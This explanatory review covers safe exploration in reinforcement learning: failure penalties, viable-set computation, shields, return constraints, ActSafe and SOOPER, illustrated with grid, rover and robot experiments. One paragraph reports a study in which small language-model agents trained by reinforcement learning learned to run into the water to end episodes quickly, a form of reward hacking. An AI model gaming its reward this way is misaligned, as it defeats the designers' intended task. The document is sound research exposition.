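A short-sighted agent needs a very large penalty if failure comes long after the mistake that causes it. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot drives off a shelf and breaks only when it hits the ground. Penalising the robot for crossing the edge instead of for landing shortens the delay and reduces the penalty needed.

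The penalty also has to outweigh any reward the agent can collect after failure has become unavoidable. In a simulation by Massiani and colleagues, a satellite failed if it crashed or flew out of radio range. When it was rewarded only for settling into the right orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When it received 1 unit per step for being at roughly the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111. This was because the satellite could collect reward while passing through that distance on its way to failure.

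Curious agents are especially likely to face this problem because they have rarely visited doomed states and may find them very novel. With a count-based novelty reward that uses base-2 logarithms, a state seen once gives about 10 units of reward after 1,000 visits across all states and about 20 after a million. A penalty that was large enough early in training may therefore be too small later, unless the designer caps the novelty reward.

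The proof doesn't cover chance events such as slipping. If crossing the ledge carries a risk p, the penalty must exceed (15 − 20p)/p to stop the agent from crossing, which is 130 at a 10% risk, 1,480 at 1% and 14,980 at 0.1%. No finite penalty can rule out every gamble, because the risk can always be smaller. A very large penalty can discourage exploration or make learning numerically unstable. The guarantee applies to exact optimal policies, which a neural network only approximates.

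### Keeping away from the edge

An agent can stay in the viable set and still pass so close to its edge that one slip would be fatal. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that a bonus for varied actions can move it further away. Their agent maximises

expected return + α × action entropy − penalty × risk of failure,

where each term is a discounted total and the temperature α sets the weight of the bonus. The entropy term is the one that the maximum occupancy principle uses when β is 0. Here it comes on top of a task reward and an explicit penalty.

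On open ground, the agent can choose evenly among four safe moves and receive ln 4 (about 1.39) units of entropy. Beside a cliff, one move is fatal, so a safe policy can receive at most ln 3 (about 1.10). The agent therefore favours routes where more of its future moves will be safe. In a grid with a cliff, raising α moved the agent's most likely path further from the edge but made the trip longer.

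The agent still takes fatal actions occasionally, as it does under the maximum occupancy principle. If a safe action is worth 10 units more than a fatal one, the agent takes the fatal one e^(−10/α) times as often, where α is the temperature. It takes the fatal action about once for every 22,000 safe choices at α = 1, but once for every 7 at α = 5. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty makes every fatal action as unlikely as the designer wants, though never impossible. Above some finite penalty, the agent's most likely action is always safe.

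They then trained agents at different temperatures and tested whether the agents could withstand random disturbances. In one task, the agent had to keep a pendulum from falling but received more reward for leaning it towards an angle that the motor could not hold. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum more upright. With disturbances of up to half the motor's maximum effort, agents avoided failure in 16% of episodes at α = 0.1 and in nearly all episodes at α = 0.5. With similarly large disturbances, a one-legged hopping robot avoided failure in 31% of episodes at α = 0.1 and 92% at α = 0.8.

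The hopping robot moved more slowly at higher temperatures, and some agents learned to stand still. The agents trained without disturbances and always took their most likely action in the tests, so the results measure how robust the trained behaviour is, not how safely the agents explored. This may be why a bonus for random actions helped here but harmed the rovers, which were still acting at random under a tight collision limit.

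### Paying for novelty only on safe paths

A designer can also withhold the exploration bonus from unsafe behaviour. Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *ExploreVLA*, a driving system that plans a path and predicts what the car's camera will see along it. The system first learns from recordings of expert drivers. If its image predictions for a path are very uncertain, the path is probably unlike those in its training data.

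In a second stage of training, the system proposes several paths for each scene. A simulator gives each path a driving score between 0 and 1, based on collision avoidance, comfort and progress. The reward is

score + w × novelty, if the score is above a threshold, and
score alone, otherwise,

where novelty also lies between 0 and 1 and w sets its weight. With a gate like this, a designer does not have to decide how much novelty is worth a collision, because a path that fails the safety test earns no bonus however novel it is.

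The gate has to depend on how dangerous a path is, not just on whether the agent survived it. On the ledge, a gate that withheld the 20 units only after a fall would have no effect, since a falling agent already receives nothing. A gate that rejected any route with more than a 1% risk would remove the reason to cross. The driving score depends on how close the car comes to a collision, so it can penalize near misses as well as crashes.

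The novelty measure worked roughly as intended. In 1,000 scenes of straight driving, changing the car's speed along a similar path gave an average novelty of 0.04, while changing its direction gave 0.29. The gain in driving performance was small, however. Measured out of 100, the average driving score was:

| Reward in the second stage | Average driving score |
|---|---|
| No second stage | 88.50 |
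| Novelty only | 88.53 |
| Driving score only | 90.19 |
| Driving score and gated novelty | 90.36 |

The experiment is also a weak test of the gate. About 99% of the paths the system proposed scored above 0.6, so thresholds of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 let almost all of them through and gave nearly identical results, between 90.21 and 90.25. Only a threshold of 0.9 excluded many paths, and it produced the score of 90.36.

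ExploreVLA can reject a dangerous path because the simulator scores it before any car drives it. An agent in an unfamiliar place has to estimate the danger itself, and if its estimate is too low, the gate will reward it for taking the risk. Sheng and colleagues also point out that training on recorded scenes gives the system little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

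## Return guarantees and action blocking in small environments

A harm budget lets a curious agent take some risks, and the agent has a reason to use the whole budget. In a small environment, a designer can often work out in advance which moves might lead to disaster and block them. If no one knows the environment that well, the agent can stay where it can probably get home, or keep to places that resemble ones it knows to be safe. These constraints limit where the agent can collect intrinsic reward without changing the reward itself.

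### Computing the viable set

When the designer knows every transition, a computer can find the viable set by elimination. It starts with all the states that are not hazards, then repeatedly removes any state from which the agent cannot be certain of staying in the set:

V₀ = all states except hazards,
Vₖ₊₁ = the states in Vₖ with at least one action whose possible results all lie in Vₖ.

The calculation ends when a pass removes nothing.

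In a simple example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. Cell 0 is lava. Cells 1 and 2 are ice, where any move may slide the agent one cell to the left. Cells 3 and 4 are ordinary floor, where every move works as intended.

| Pass | Cells in the set | Cell removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | Every move may slide the agent into the lava |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | Every move may slide the agent to cell 1 |
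| 3 | 3, 4 | None | The agent can move between these cells forever |

The viable set is cells 3 and 4, and blocking the move from 3 to 2 is enough to keep the agent there. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, call a move from a safe state to an unsafe one a "fault". A rule that checked only one step ahead would miss this fault, because cell 2 does not touch the lava. The agent could then move to cell 2, slide to cell 1 and have only dangerous moves left.

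The calculation guarantees that the agent can avoid the lava forever, but it excludes half of the harmless cells. It would exclude them even if the ice caused a slide only once in a million moves. The designer has to know every possible result of every action, though not how likely each one is.

Elimination is quick in a corridor, but richer environments have many more states. Adding ten on/off switches multiplies the number of states by 1,024. Researchers have therefore developed search methods for deciding whether a particular state is safe. Schmalz and Jain show that a leading one, TarjanSafe, takes exponential time in the worst case.

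### Shielding

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions while the agent learns and acts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the designer supplies a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment, which must allow for everything the real environment might do. An algorithm then treats safety as a game against an environment that always makes the worst possible move. The states from which the agent can win form the viable set.

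The rule can cover sequences of actions as well as single states. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow could add 6 litres. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the designer does not need to know this.

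A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, taking it could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The guarantee does not hold if the real environment does something that the model rules out.

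Shields were tested in two grid worlds where a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order. In a 9 × 9 grid, it had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15 × 9 grid, it had to avoid walls and another moving robot. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the robots without shields received negative rewards, and shielded robots tended to learn faster. In a driving simulation, a car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed.

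A shield can protect anything the designer can describe in the rule, including other people's property. If the model overestimates the danger, the shield also blocks harmless actions. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the main drawback of their method to be that it needs a model, but argue that this is unavoidable, since something has to determine which actions are unsafe in each state.

### Why a curious agent keeps pushing against a shield

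The agents in these experiments pursued tasks, but an agent driven by intrinsic reward can stay attracted to the places a shield keeps it out of, because it never gets to explore them.

Suppose the corridor agent receives a novelty reward computed with base-2 logarithms and has divided 1,000 steps equally between cells 3 and 4. Each of these cells now gives a reward of 1 unit. If the agent counts cell 2 as visited once, it expects about 10 units there, and more as time goes on. The shield blocks every attempt to reach cell 2, so visits never reduce its novelty. Information gain has a similar problem because a blocked action provides no data.

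The effect on behaviour depends on what the agent records. In Alshiekh and colleagues' design, the agent learns which action the shield substituted for its own, so a curious agent would know that it had still not moved left from cell 3 and might keep trying. If it recorded only the action it had chosen, it would wrongly learn that moving left from cell 3 leads somewhere safe and familiar. It would lose interest in the move, but it could walk onto the ice if someone removed the shield.

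A designer can punish the agent for choosing a blocked action, but the punishment has to grow along with the novelty reward. A simpler method is to give the list of permitted actions to the agent's planner, which then treats cell 2 as unreachable. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-posed shield has to stay on after training, whether or not the designer punishes blocked choices.

### Shields that accept a small risk

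A shield that allowed no risk would never let an agent cross the ledge, however unlikely a slip was. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software for shields that allow some risk. It defines an action's risk as the probability of eventually reaching a hazard if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every available action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky action.

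In the corridor, suppose that each move on the ice has a 10% chance of sliding the agent left and otherwise works as intended. The safest policy is to head right, so the risks from the two icy cells are

risk(2) = 0.1 × risk(1), and
risk(1) = 0.1 + 0.9 × risk(2).

Solving these equations gives a risk of about 1.1% from cell 2 and 11% from cell 1. A shield with a threshold of 1% still keeps the agent off the ice. With a threshold of 2%, the agent can step onto cell 2 but then has to head straight back.

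The threshold limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk over an agent's lifetime. An agent that visited cell 2 a hundred times would have about a 67% chance of ending up in the lava, even though the shield allowed every visit. This accumulated risk is a particular concern for agents drawn to randomness, such as Mantiuk and colleagues' information-seeking agent.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a grid where slippery tiles led past lava. Over five runs, the shielded agents on average earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal fairly well, but it fell into the lava throughout training. In another grid, a shield with a threshold of zero kept the agent away from a patrolling opponent, which the unshielded agent never learned to avoid effectively.

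The software can generate the model for its own grid worlds, but in other environments the designer usually has to write one. The model also has to list every state separately, which restricts it to small environments.

### Exploring only where return is likely

An agent without a reliable model can reason about whether it will be able to get back. Moldovan and Abbeel start with a belief, which assigns probabilities to different ways the environment might work. Their agent may follow an exploration policy only if it could probably return home after a recall at an unpredictable moment:

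average probability of getting home after a recall ≥ δ.

The designer chooses the safety level δ. The average covers all possible environments, paths and recall times. A recall happens at each step with probability 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 it comes after 100 steps on average.

In the ledge example, an agent recalled from the far room has to cross the ledge twice in total, so its chance of getting home is (1 − p)², where p is the chance of slipping on each crossing. For this to be at least 99%, p can be no more than about 0.5%.

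The agent needs one return policy that works without knowing which possible environment is real. Suppose a cave has two tunnels, an upper and a lower. One leads out and the other is a trap, and each is equally likely to be the way out. A way out exists, but entering the cave is unsafe because the agent does not know which tunnel to take.

Planning with average probabilities can also mislead an agent. If a door is equally likely to be permanently locked or permanently unlocked, an agent that uses the average would give each attempt a 50% chance of success and expect to get through after a few tries. But if the first try fails, all the others will too.

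Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets their condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. The agent plans with average probabilities but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If a move either always works or always fails, and the agent believes it works with probability q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q) per attempt.

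One of their grids shows the effect. The agent's way back is blocked for one of the five equally likely heights of an unseen square, so its true chance of returning is 80%. The penalty is 0.32, and the estimated chance v satisfies

v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, which gives v = 0.6.

The agent treats a 20% risk of getting stuck as 40%. It never underestimates the risk if its beliefs are correct, but it turns down some trips that would meet the designer's safety level.

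#### Grid and Mars experiments

In the grid experiments, each square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any number of levels but climb only one at a time, and it could see the heights of neighbouring squares. An ordinary explorer that headed for unknown squares sometimes got stuck at the bottom of a cliff before it had seen the whole map. In randomly generated grids, the agent explored a larger share of the map with the return constraint than without it. The ordinary explorer did worse because it was designed as if every mistake could be undone.

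Moldovan and Abbeel then simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. It had rough height data from orbit and could measure nearby heights more accurately. They measured exploration over 15,000 steps by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty, or entropy, about the terrain:

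| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Average planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious constrained rover learned more than twice as much. Among the constrained rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more. A rover that planned with average probabilities and no penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, even at a safety level of 0.98.

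These results come from one area of terrain, so they do not show how often a rover with a safety level of 0.70 would get stuck. The safety level applies to each round of planning separately, so the risk accumulates. An agent that took the full 2% risk it was allowed in each of 50 independent rounds would have about a 64% chance of getting stuck.

The return constraint preserves the agent's way home but does not prevent damage that leaves that route open. It also rules out one-way trips, even to a larger area where the agent could explore safely for the rest of its life. The agent must also start with a belief about how what it can observe relates to places it has not visited.

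### Growing a safe set from known ground

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) studies an agent that knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state has a safety value, which the agent can measure with some error, and is safe if that value is at least h. The agent starts in a set of states known to be safe and assumes that nearby states have similar safety values.

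Let L be the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance. If the agent is confident that the value at a state s′ is at least l(s′), it can classify another state s as safe when

l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

For example, suppose h is 0 and L is 1 per cell. If a cell has a value of at least 3, every cell within three steps must be safe. The agent can extend this safe area by taking a measurement at its edge.

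Before visiting a new state, the agent also checks that it can reach the state and return through states it has classified as safe. It explores the state whose safety value is most uncertain, choosing only among states that it already considers safe enough to visit and that might help it extend the safe set.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds the whole area it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that transitions are predictable and that the agent knows how quickly safety values can change. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, extends related ideas to environments with continuous dynamics that the agent has to learn.

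The experiment used the same part of Mars as Moldovan and Abbeel's, but with one-metre squares in an area of 120 by 70 metres. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the researchers set the safety limit at 25 degrees. There was a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe action:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
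| No effort to extend the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| No check for a way back | Soon got stuck |
| No safety limit | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random actions | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The comparison shows that the rover needed both the safety limit and the check for a way back. In the successful run, however, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower margins of error than the proof requires, because a guarantee over all rounds together would have made the rover very conservative. They also had to tune the model to this terrain.

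The method depends on danger appearing gradually. If the safety value can drop from 10 on ordinary floor to −10 on neighbouring lava, L has to be at least 20. The agent then cannot tell from a value of 10 whether the next cell is safe, so the safe set cannot grow. The method also keeps the agent out of any safe area beyond an unsafe strip, and out of some safe cells near the edge of a hazard.

### The island and lava tasks

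*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a widely used set of small test environments, includes one task, the island task, where danger appears gradually. A robot has to reach a goal without touching the surrounding water, which would break it and end the episode. At every step, the robot receives its distance from the nearest water, counted in moves. The robot must avoid the water during learning as well as afterwards.

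The distance reading is enough for this. One move changes the reading by at most 1, so every move is safe when the reading is 2 or more. When it is 1, the robot can go back the way it came.

Leike and colleagues trained two leading algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but they entered the water more than 100 times during training. Neither algorithm could treat the distance to the water as a constraint, so neither used it.

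The lava task tests how well an agent copes with a small change. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, which then moves one cell up or down for the test. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1. With the bridge moved, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. A shield computed for the original map would also have the bridge in the wrong place.

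More recently, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) included the agent's distance from water in its state description for the island task. The agent then learned to distinguish risky cells from safe ones, explored efficiently and found the best policy. Without the distance, bad experiences discouraged exploration, and the agent settled for a worse route. The distance helps the agent learn from its mistakes but does not block any moves, so it does not guarantee safety.

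Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models the same tasks, drawn as grids of text symbols. They told the models which actions were available, but not the goal or the dangers. Without any training on the tasks, all four models nearly solved the island, scoring 43.7 to 46.0 where the maximum is about 45. The models could recognise some hazards from their symbols, such as L for lava, so they did not have to learn about every hazard by dying. They may also have seen descriptions of these tasks in their training data.

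The models did much worse when the lava moved, with average scores between −54.7 and −6.5 against a maximum of about 40. GPT-5-mini sometimes recognised the lava but still moved into it because it misjudged its own position.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the tasks with reinforcement learning. The models' scores on the lava task improved steadily, but on the island, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They seem to have treated the water as the goal, since reaching either one ends the episode. Training then reinforced this behavior, because dying quickly lost fewer points than searching for a long time and failing. A model with 14 billion parameters reached the goal with a nearly perfect score in one training run, but not consistently across runs.

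## Seeking information inside a set of policies known to be safe

An agent on a small grid can list the safe cells, but a robot arm or a car has infinitely many possible states, and its designer rarely knows exactly how it will respond to each command. ActSafe, a method by As and colleagues, therefore judges whole policies instead of single states. The agent learns a model of how its environment responds to its actions. It then follows only policies that would stay safe even if the model were wrong by its full margin of error, and among these it prefers the ones from which it will learn the most.

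### Seeking information without a safety limit

The drive in ActSafe comes from OPAX, an algorithm that Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*. An OPAX agent has no task. Its model predicts the next state and attaches an epistemic uncertainty u to the prediction, while the environment adds random noise of typical size σ. For each step, and for each number that describes the state, the agent collects

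½ log(1 + u²/σ²).

With logarithms to base 2, a prediction whose uncertainty is three times the noise contributes about 1.7 bits, and one whose uncertainty is a tenth of the noise contributes less than 0.01 bits, while noise alone contributes nothing. Sukhija and colleagues prove that the information gained in an episode can't exceed the sum of these contributions.

To plan, the agent has to predict where its actions will lead, which it is still learning to do. OPAX plans optimistically, which means that among all the models that fit the data, it uses the one that predicts the most informative trajectory. If the actual trajectory is different, the agent has still learned something about its model. Under certain conditions, its uncertainty shrinks to zero for every state and action it can reach within an episode.

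In simulations, the agent could later use a model learned this way for tasks it had never practised. OPAX did about as well as an algorithm trained for particular tasks, and much better when the task changed. It also worked with a robot arm and four blocks, a system whose state takes 58 numbers to describe. But its objective has no term for harm, so the agent seeks out a crash it can't yet predict as much as any other unfamiliar event.

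### The ActSafe loop

ActSafe keeps this drive and adds a budget d for the expected cost of each episode, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The agent begins with a safe seed, which here is at least one policy known to meet the budget. It then repeats five steps:

1. It fits a model to all the data so far, with a margin of error around each prediction. Every model within these margins counts as plausible.
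2. For each policy it considers, it finds the plausible model under which that policy would do the most harm. It rejects the policy if this worst-case cost exceeds d.
3. From the remaining policies, it picks the one that should pass through the most uncertain states and actions.
4. It follows this policy for one episode and records what happens.
5. It updates the model. The margins shrink, worst-case costs fall, and more policies pass the test in step 2.

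In steps 2 and 3, the agent solves the problem

maximise over π and f: expected total uncertainty when following π under model f,
subject to: expected cost of π under f′ ≤ d, for every plausible model f′.

The agent therefore evaluates each policy with two models: one that predicts the most informative outcome, to estimate what the agent will learn, and one that predicts the most harmful outcome, to check whether the policy is safe.

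In the ledge example, suppose the budget allows a 1% chance of falling. The agent's data are consistent with any chance of slipping between 0.1% and 6%, so it is not allowed to cross. It can still practise on a strip of similar stone in the safe room. If this narrows the range to between 0.1% and 0.8%, the agent may cross, because even the worst plausible risk is now within budget. If practice instead shows that the risk is close to 10%, the agent stays where it is because it knows the crossing exceeds the budget, and no longer because it is being pessimistic about an uncertain risk.

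The example works only if the agent's model links the strip to the ledge.

### Why curiosity helps the agent stay safe

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, which describes CERL, a forerunner of ActSafe, divides safe exploration into three problems: estimating which policies are safe, improving the agent's behaviour within that set, and enlarging the set. CERL handles the first two through pessimism. The third generally requires some exploration for its own sake.

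An agent that pursues only a task reward may never do this exploration. Suppose the best route to a goal is safe, but the agent can't prove it without data from a part of the room that holds no reward. The agent has no reason to go there, so it takes the best route it can already certify. An agent that seeks uncertainty visits that part of the room anyway, and may then certify the better route.

Information gain led an agent to its death in the grid of lava and ice, but in ActSafe a similar drive produces the evidence that allows the agent to expand its set of permitted policies. The drive reduces uncertainty across all the permitted policies rather than prioritizing the evidence that matters most for safety, so the agent may spend many episodes studying things unrelated to any hazard.

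ActSafe explores in this way for a fixed number of episodes and then switches to a task reward. A purely intrinsically motivated agent would stay in the first stage and eventually run out of things to learn within the area it could certify as safe.

### What the guarantee covers

As and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. After a finite number of episodes, the agent can also find a policy whose task reward is within a tolerance ε of the best it could have reached safely.

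The proof's guarantee holds only if the dynamics and the cost change smoothly, so that a slightly different state or action never has a very different effect. The random noise must also follow a bell curve of the same width everywhere. The agent must know the cost function, so it can tell how harmful any state would be and is unsure only about which states its actions will lead to. Its margins of error must be calibrated, so that the true dynamics lie within all of them at once with high probability. The agent also needs the safe seed.

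To get calibrated uncertainty estimates, As and colleagues use Gaussian processes, which predict an unknown function from nearby data, with uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. The estimates are calibrated if the true dynamics belong to a suitable class of smooth functions.

In the version of ActSafe that the proof covers, the agent adds a new policy π when

worst-case cost of π′ + distance between π and π′ ≤ d

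for some policy π′ that it has already certified. The distance is an upper limit on how much more harm π could do than π′. If the budget is 1 and the worst-case cost of π′ is 0.7, the agent can add a policy at a distance of 0.2 but not one at 0.4. Once more data have lowered the worst-case cost to 0.5, it can add both.

In practice, such steps would be tiny. For example, an episode might have 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.1, and dynamics in which changing an action by one unit moves the next state by at most one unit. For two policies to be within a distance of 0.1, their actions must then differ by no more than about a millionth of a unit at each step. As with safe sets on a grid, the agent can't reach a better policy if every gradual path to it passes through unsafe policies.

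The number of episodes can also be very large. With everything else fixed, the proof requires at least four times as many episodes if the tolerance ε is halved, and at least 64 times as many if the episode length is doubled.

The guarantee limits the average harm per episode, so risk still accumulates over many episodes, as it does with a shield that allows a small risk. The proof also assumes that something returns the agent to the start after each episode.

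*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics (2025)* differs on both points. Its algorithm estimates the probability that the system is safe at each moment of a planned trajectory, subtracts a margin for error, and selects the trajectory only if the result never falls below a set level. It applies a similar test to the probability that the trajectory resets the system. If the required level is 95% and the estimate is 97%, the algorithm rejects the trajectory while the margin is 4 percentage points and can accept it once the margin is 1 point.

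### Finding the worst case in practice

There are infinitely many plausible models, so an agent can't check them all. As and colleagues used two shortcuts. For simple systems, they simulated several possible trajectories for each plan and took the highest cost among them. For robots with cameras, they trained several neural networks on the same data and used the disagreement between the networks as a measure of uncertainty. They then added a penalty to the cost:

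pessimistic cost = predicted cost + λ × disagreement.

If λ is large enough, this figure is at least as high as the true expected cost. As and colleagues tuned λ for the robot experiments instead of deriving it, so their theorem does not apply to those experiments.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid the penalty in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* by drawing a finite number of models from those that fit the data and requiring the policy to be safe under all of them. They also replace the exploration bonus with a constraint on epistemic uncertainty. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots.

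Checking a policy against more models makes it more likely that a danger will be detected. If a policy is unsafe under 5% of the plausible models, a random sample of ten models will include none of that 5% about 60% of the time, and a sample of 100 will include none about 0.6% of the time. Adding models helps less if they make the same mistakes, as networks trained on the same data may.

### Tests on pendulums and carts

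The first tests of ActSafe, by As and colleagues, used Gaussian processes on two standard problems. In one, the agent had to learn how a pendulum moves without letting it swing too fast. In the other, it controlled a cart carrying a pole and was supposed to keep the cart near the centre of its track. After ten episodes of exploration, the agent used its model to swing the pendulum or pole upright.

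ActSafe never broke the safety limits while it was learning. OPAX did, and so did a version of ActSafe that used only its average prediction and ignored the margins of error. In the pendulum task, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the range of possible movements well, but only ActSafe stayed inside the boundary. Because it was more cautious, ActSafe ended with a lower reward on the swing-up task than the two unsafe methods.

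The theorem does not strictly cover the pendulum task, which had a cost budget of zero. Gaussian noise can in principle push the pendulum past any speed limit, so every policy has a slightly positive expected cost. No violations occurred over ten episodes in the experiment, but the proof does not guarantee this.

### Tests with cameras

The second set of tests used Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without hitting obstacles. The robot saw only camera images. A neural network that starts with random weights can't judge what is dangerous, so As and colleagues didn't apply the safety requirement to the first 200,000 of the five million training steps, the equivalent of 200 full episodes.

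After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the safety limit far less than three other algorithms. One of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward but incurred much higher costs. ActSafe stayed safer partly because it enforced the budget with a log barrier instead of the multiplier described earlier. A log barrier is a penalty that grows without limit as the estimated cost approaches the budget. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with a multiplier method, the agent exceeded the budget despite having the same warm-up data.

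The safety standard in these tests was weaker than survival. The limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a robot could hit several obstacles and still count as safe. An agent with one life would also need to do its warm-up somewhere harmless.

As and colleagues tried this by letting an agent explore a "simulator" for 300,000 steps and then changing the strength of its motors and the damping of the floor. Without both pessimism and the log barrier, the agent did not always adapt safely. Pessimism sometimes lowered its reward after the change. How cautious the agent needs to be depends on how closely the simulator matches the environment where it will operate.

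Another experiment compared ActSafe with OPAX on a simulated humanoid that had to walk through a field of poles. The safety cost rose when the robot hit a pole or fell over. ActSafe had far fewer violations than OPAX, and its reward was competitive.

### When rewards are hard to find

In many tasks, the agent receives no reward until it is close to success. To test ActSafe in this setting, As and colleagues removed most of the guidance from the three Safety Gym tasks and compared ActSafe with a greedy agent that pursued only the task reward. ActSafe did substantially better in all three tasks and exceeded the safety limit only once.

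ActSafe was also tested on a harder version of a cart-and-pole task, which rewarded the agent only when the pole was upright and the cart was near the centre, and penalised large actions. Random and greedy exploration both failed to find a useful policy. An agent given a bonus for uncertainty on top of the task reward succeeded, but ActSafe, which explored only for information before turning to the task, did better.

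After a million steps of exploration, ActSafe had learned enough to solve the task. OPAX needed 1.25 million, because it also explored states where the cart was far from the centre. A safety constraint can therefore speed up learning when the useful states lie inside the safe region, but ActSafe would not have found a reward outside that region.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues criticize ActSafe because its exploration phase ignores the task, so an agent may perform badly for a long time before it becomes useful. Their method, SOOPER, learns the task while exploring. The agent starts with a prior policy that is safe but performs the task poorly. The designer can train this policy in a simulator or from existing data.

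Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode to the worst-case cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses instead. Suppose the budget is 1, the agent has already incurred 0.4, and there is no discounting. The agent may take an action with a worst-case future cost of 0.5, for a total of 0.9, but not one with a worst-case future cost of 0.7, for a total of 1.1.

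Like a shield, the check blocks some of the agent's choices, but the agent learns the model that the check uses from experience. The fallback also lets the agent visit states that the prior policy would never enter on its own, as long as the prior policy could take over from there at an acceptable cost.

A curious agent may keep triggering such a check. Wendl and colleagues address this while the agent practises inside its learned model. Each imagined episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there, instead of any further imagined reward. This avoids the problem of valuing the ending at zero, and the agent gains by staying in control only if it can do better than the prior policy.

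The agent continued to incur high costs in two of the tasks when the researchers removed these endings. When they kept the endings, it relied on the prior policy less and less.

The agent maximises the task reward plus a bonus for uncertainty:

task reward + w × model uncertainty.

The weight w controls how much the agent searches for better behaviour and how much it tries to enlarge the set of safe policies. In a cart-and-pole task, the agent explored too little to find good policies when w was small, and spent too much time exploring when w was large. SOOPER therefore uses an intrinsic reward but is not purely intrinsically motivated.

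#### Guarantees and results

Under assumptions similar to those of ActSafe, Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within budget in every episode with high probability. They also bound the agent's total regret, the reward it loses over training compared with the best safe policy. Apart from a factor that depends on how complex the dynamics are, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound on the average loss per episode. ActSafe's theorem concerns only the agent's final policy.

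The prior policy must be safe under every model that fits the designer's initial knowledge. If a simulator leaves out something important, the designer must allow for a larger error, and the prior policy must be more cautious. In one test, SOOPER started from each of three prior policies that differed in caution, and each time it reached the best performance without breaking the limit.

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other algorithms on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a racing car. The tasks' dynamics differed from those the prior policy had trained on. Only SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks, and on each it earned at least as much reward as any other algorithm that stayed within budget. It also remained safe when the researchers randomly disturbed its actions by up to an eighth of their full range.

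The prior policy protected the agent and also helped it learn. In a navigation task with a small target, Wendl and colleagues compared a prior policy trained on a larger target with a simple rule that stopped the robot in case of danger. Both kept the robot safe, but it learned faster with the prior policy. Agents learning the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

The researchers then tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car, which received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within its safety limit throughout. In another experiment, they trained the prior policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

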